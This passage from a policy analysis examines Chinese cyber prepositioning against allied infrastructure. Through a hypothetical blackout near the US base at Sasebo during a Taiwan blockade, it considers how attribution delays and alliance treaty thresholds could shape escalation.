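| Japan | Theft of information | Suspected |
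| Singapore | Attacks on infrastructure by a group called UNC3886 | No |
| Canada and New Zealand | A warning that they could be affected | Yes, but only as a possible threat |

Outside the United States, the clearest evidence of preparation for sabotage comes from Australia. In November 2025 Burgess said that Chinese hackers had been probing Australian infrastructure, and Beijing protested (University of Queensland, 2025). In June 2026 ASIO disclosed that hackers working for a foreign state had entered an infrastructure company's network, mapped it and kept their access for potential sabotage. ASIO believed that the same state had compromised many countries in the region. SC Media's *ASIO establishes dedicated teams to counter nation-state cyber sabotage* (2026) does not name the state.

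The Australian government dealt with 1,524 cyber incidents in the year to June 2026, and none of them made an essential system unavailable. Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026) also reports that incidents affecting national security or the country's most important systems fell from 50 to 23. These figures are encouraging about actual damage, but they don't rule out prepositioning, which does no damage until someone uses the access.

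Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 2.63 million Chinese intrusion attempts a day against infrastructure in 2025, up from 1.23 million in 2023, according to the Taipei Times (2026). These figures are alarming but hard to interpret, because most of the attempts were probably automated probes that failed. The timing of the attacks is more revealing than their number. CyberScoop's *Taiwan blames Chinese ‘cyber army’ for rise in millions of daily intrusion* reports that they rose and fell to some extent with Chinese military patrols, which suggests that Beijing coordinates the two.

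Japan is the most important gap in the public record because it hosts so many American bases. In January 2025 Japanese police blamed a suspected Chinese group, MirrorFace, for about 200 attacks since 2019, mostly to steal information about security and technology. The Japanese government does not appear to have reported any Chinese preparations to sabotage its ports or power grid. It may have found none or chosen not to disclose them, and it has had limited powers to look. A law passed in May 2025 lets the government monitor more internet traffic and disable attackers' servers, but it does not take full effect until 2027.

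Singapore's government said in July 2025 that a group called UNC3886 was attacking its infrastructure, but it declined to say who was behind the attacks. Google's researchers link the group to China. Singapore is small and trades heavily with China, so it has good reason to leave the accusation to a private company.

### AI-enabled attacks by unknown hackers

On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that hackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against infrastructure, government and police around the world since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that the FBI did not name the attackers, and that CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The tools speed up the attacks, but people still choose the targets, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). The Australian government gave a similar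 warning in October and said that hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea had targeted Australia and its allies (The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*, 2026).

Neither warning links the AI-enabled campaigns to Taiwan, and the FBI's does not link them to China. One of the tools was free for anyone to download until October, so the attackers could as easily be criminals as spies. That uncertainty is itself a problem for alliances, because a blackout during a crisis used to point to one of the few governments able to break into a power company. As more people gain that ability, a state can more easily hide its role, and criminals can cause an outage that a frightened government blames on its enemy.

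### Ports and power fail in Japan during a blockade

Suppose China blockades Taiwan but does not fire on American or Japanese forces. The US Navy is loading ships at Sasebo, its base on the Japanese island of Kyushu. On the fourth day the computers at a nearby container port stop working, and a few hours later much of the island loses power. The base has generators, but many of its workers and supplies come from outside, so its ships leave late. TSMC's factory at Kumamoto, also on Kyushu, shuts down. American officers have worried about something like this for years. *Volt Typhoon hacks likely to inspire copycats, CNMF’s Mahlock says* (Demarest, 2024) warned that attacks on civilian infrastructure could hamper an American military response.

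The attacker is probably targeting the US Navy, but the damage is on Japanese territory and mostly to Japanese companies. If the outage counts as an armed attack, Japan is the victim. It could defend itself as if a missile had hit the port, without first deciding that an attack on another country threatened its survival.

In the *Joint Statement of the Security Consultative Committee* (2019), Japanese and U.S. ministers declared that a cyberattack could "in certain circumstances" be an armed attack under Article V of the security treaty. The two governments would consult and decide case by case. Pacific Forum says Tokyo had reportedly pressed Washington for this commitment, as a junior ally afraid of abandonment might. The ministers also agreed that each country must protect its own infrastructure, so the base at Sasebo depends on how well Japanese companies defend their networks.

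NATO members decide case by case whether a cyberattack triggers Article 5, the alliance's promise of mutual defence. Their 2021 communiqué, quoted by The Register (2021), added that the "cumulative" effect of several cyberattacks might amount to an armed attack. According to Defense One (2021), the word "cumulative" is the most important change because it lets NATO count together attacks that would each be too small to qualify. The United States and Australia agreed in 2011 to consult about cyberattacks under ANZUS, according to the National Security Archive.

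None of these agreements sets a threshold in deaths, money or hours without power. Many lawyers would ask whether the effects resembled those of a bombing. A two-day blackout that delayed some ships probably would not qualify, but a longer one that killed hospital patients might.

The North Atlantic Treaty covers the American mainland but not Japan or Guam. If China also used a cyberattack to shut down ports in California and delay reinforcements, Washington could ask its European allies to treat this as an attack on them all. On paper, at least, a cyberattack on California could bring more countries into a war over Taiwan than a missile attack on Guam could.

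Before invoking any treaty, the allies would want to know who caused the outage. In four well-known cases, the United States or Britain took between three and a half weeks and nearly eight months to publicly accuse another state.

| Cyberattack | Country blamed | Days until Washington or London accused it |
|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, November 2014 | North Korea | 25 |
| Albanian government services, July 2022 | Iran | 54 |
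| Viasat satellite network, February 2022 | Russia | 75 |
| NotPetya malware, June 2017 | Russia | 233 |

A victim may publicly blame an attacker sooner than its allies do. Ukraine, which NotPetya hit hardest, blamed Russia within days, but its Western partners waited until the following February. Officials usually suspect someone much sooner than they say so, and during a blockade officials in Tokyo would suspect China, though they might be wrong. In July 2023 criminals using ransomware halted container handling at Nagoya, one of Japan's busiest ports, for more than two days. If that had happened during a blockade, few people would have suspected criminals first. The outage was also much shorter than the time Washington or London took to make any of the accusations in the table.

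The outage could keep Japan out of the war or bring it in. Burgess lists deterring Australia from acting in an overseas conflict as a possible motive for sabotage, and Beijing might hope to deter Japan in the same way. Residents without power might blame the American base, as some Gulf citizens did after Iran's attacks. But Chinese trade pressure has tended to push its targets closer to the United States, and a blackout could do the same.

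An outage is easier to overlook than a missile strike. The Japanese government could call it a technical fault and wait for the results of an investigation if it wanted to stay out of the war, or call it an attack if it wanted to help the Americans. A short outage would therefore probably reinforce whatever Tokyo already wanted to do. If many people died, the government would find it much harder to stay out.

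Tokyo would have another reason to hesitate, because declaring the outage an armed attack would let American forces fight in Japan's defence from the bases without prior consultation. Tokyo would then have less control over what they did next. Washington might press for the declaration for the same reason. Albania faced a milder version of this choice in 2022, when it considered asking NATO to invoke Article 5 but cut diplomatic relations with Iran instead.

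### Do cyberattacks lead to war?

Research on past cyberattacks suggests that they rarely lead to escalation. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness examined 126 pairs of rival states between 2001 and 2011 and found that only 20 had engaged in cyber conflict, usually at a low level. In survey experiments that Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published in 2019, Americans were more reluctant to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack that did the same damage.

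Governments sometimes use cyberattacks as a substitute for force. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes, and the United States reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argue that cyberattacks are poor tools for escalating a conflict, because they take a long time to prepare and their effects are uncertain and often temporary. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov studied the fighting in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2016 and found no sign that cyberattacks changed what either side did on the battlefield.

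Most of this evidence comes from countries that were not fighting each other openly, and many of them may have chosen cyberattacks to avoid a war. If China used its access during a blockade, it would be trying to help its military operation succeed. It might also have to act quickly if it expected its opponents to search their networks and remove its access as soon as a crisis began.

A blackout could also be a warning of a military attack. Russia attacked the Viasat network about an hour before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. If the port and the power failed around Sasebo, an American commander would have to consider that missiles might be next, and could reasonably put the base's air defences into automatic mode. The crews would be on edge, and might lack some of the communications they rely on to recognise friendly or civilian aircraft. A cyberattack that killed nobody could therefore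 lead the base to shoot down one of these aircraft and kill the people aboard.

The Viasat case also gives some reassurance. The wartime cyberattack spread to Germany, a NATO member, where it cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines. Germany did not respond with force, and the war did not widen. But the turbines kept running, and no German base was sending forces into the fighting, so an outage around Sasebo would be harder to ignore.

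Volt Typhoon's long inactivity does not show whether Beijing wants access to American power and water systems only to deter the United States or plans to shut them down on the first day of a war. In either case, it would leave them running in peacetime.

The United States and Japan could limit the effects of the outage whichever explanation is true. Larger fuel stocks, spare generators and separate communications at the bases would let American ships leave on time and give Tokyo more time to find out what had happened. Japan could protect the ports and power lines that serve the bases first, though its companies may ask why they should pay for improvements that mainly help the US Navy. The two governments could also agree in advance on who would investigate an outage and what evidence they would need before calling it an attack. A joint team could not finish investigating in a day, but it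 might rule out a ransomware gang before anyone invoked the treaty.
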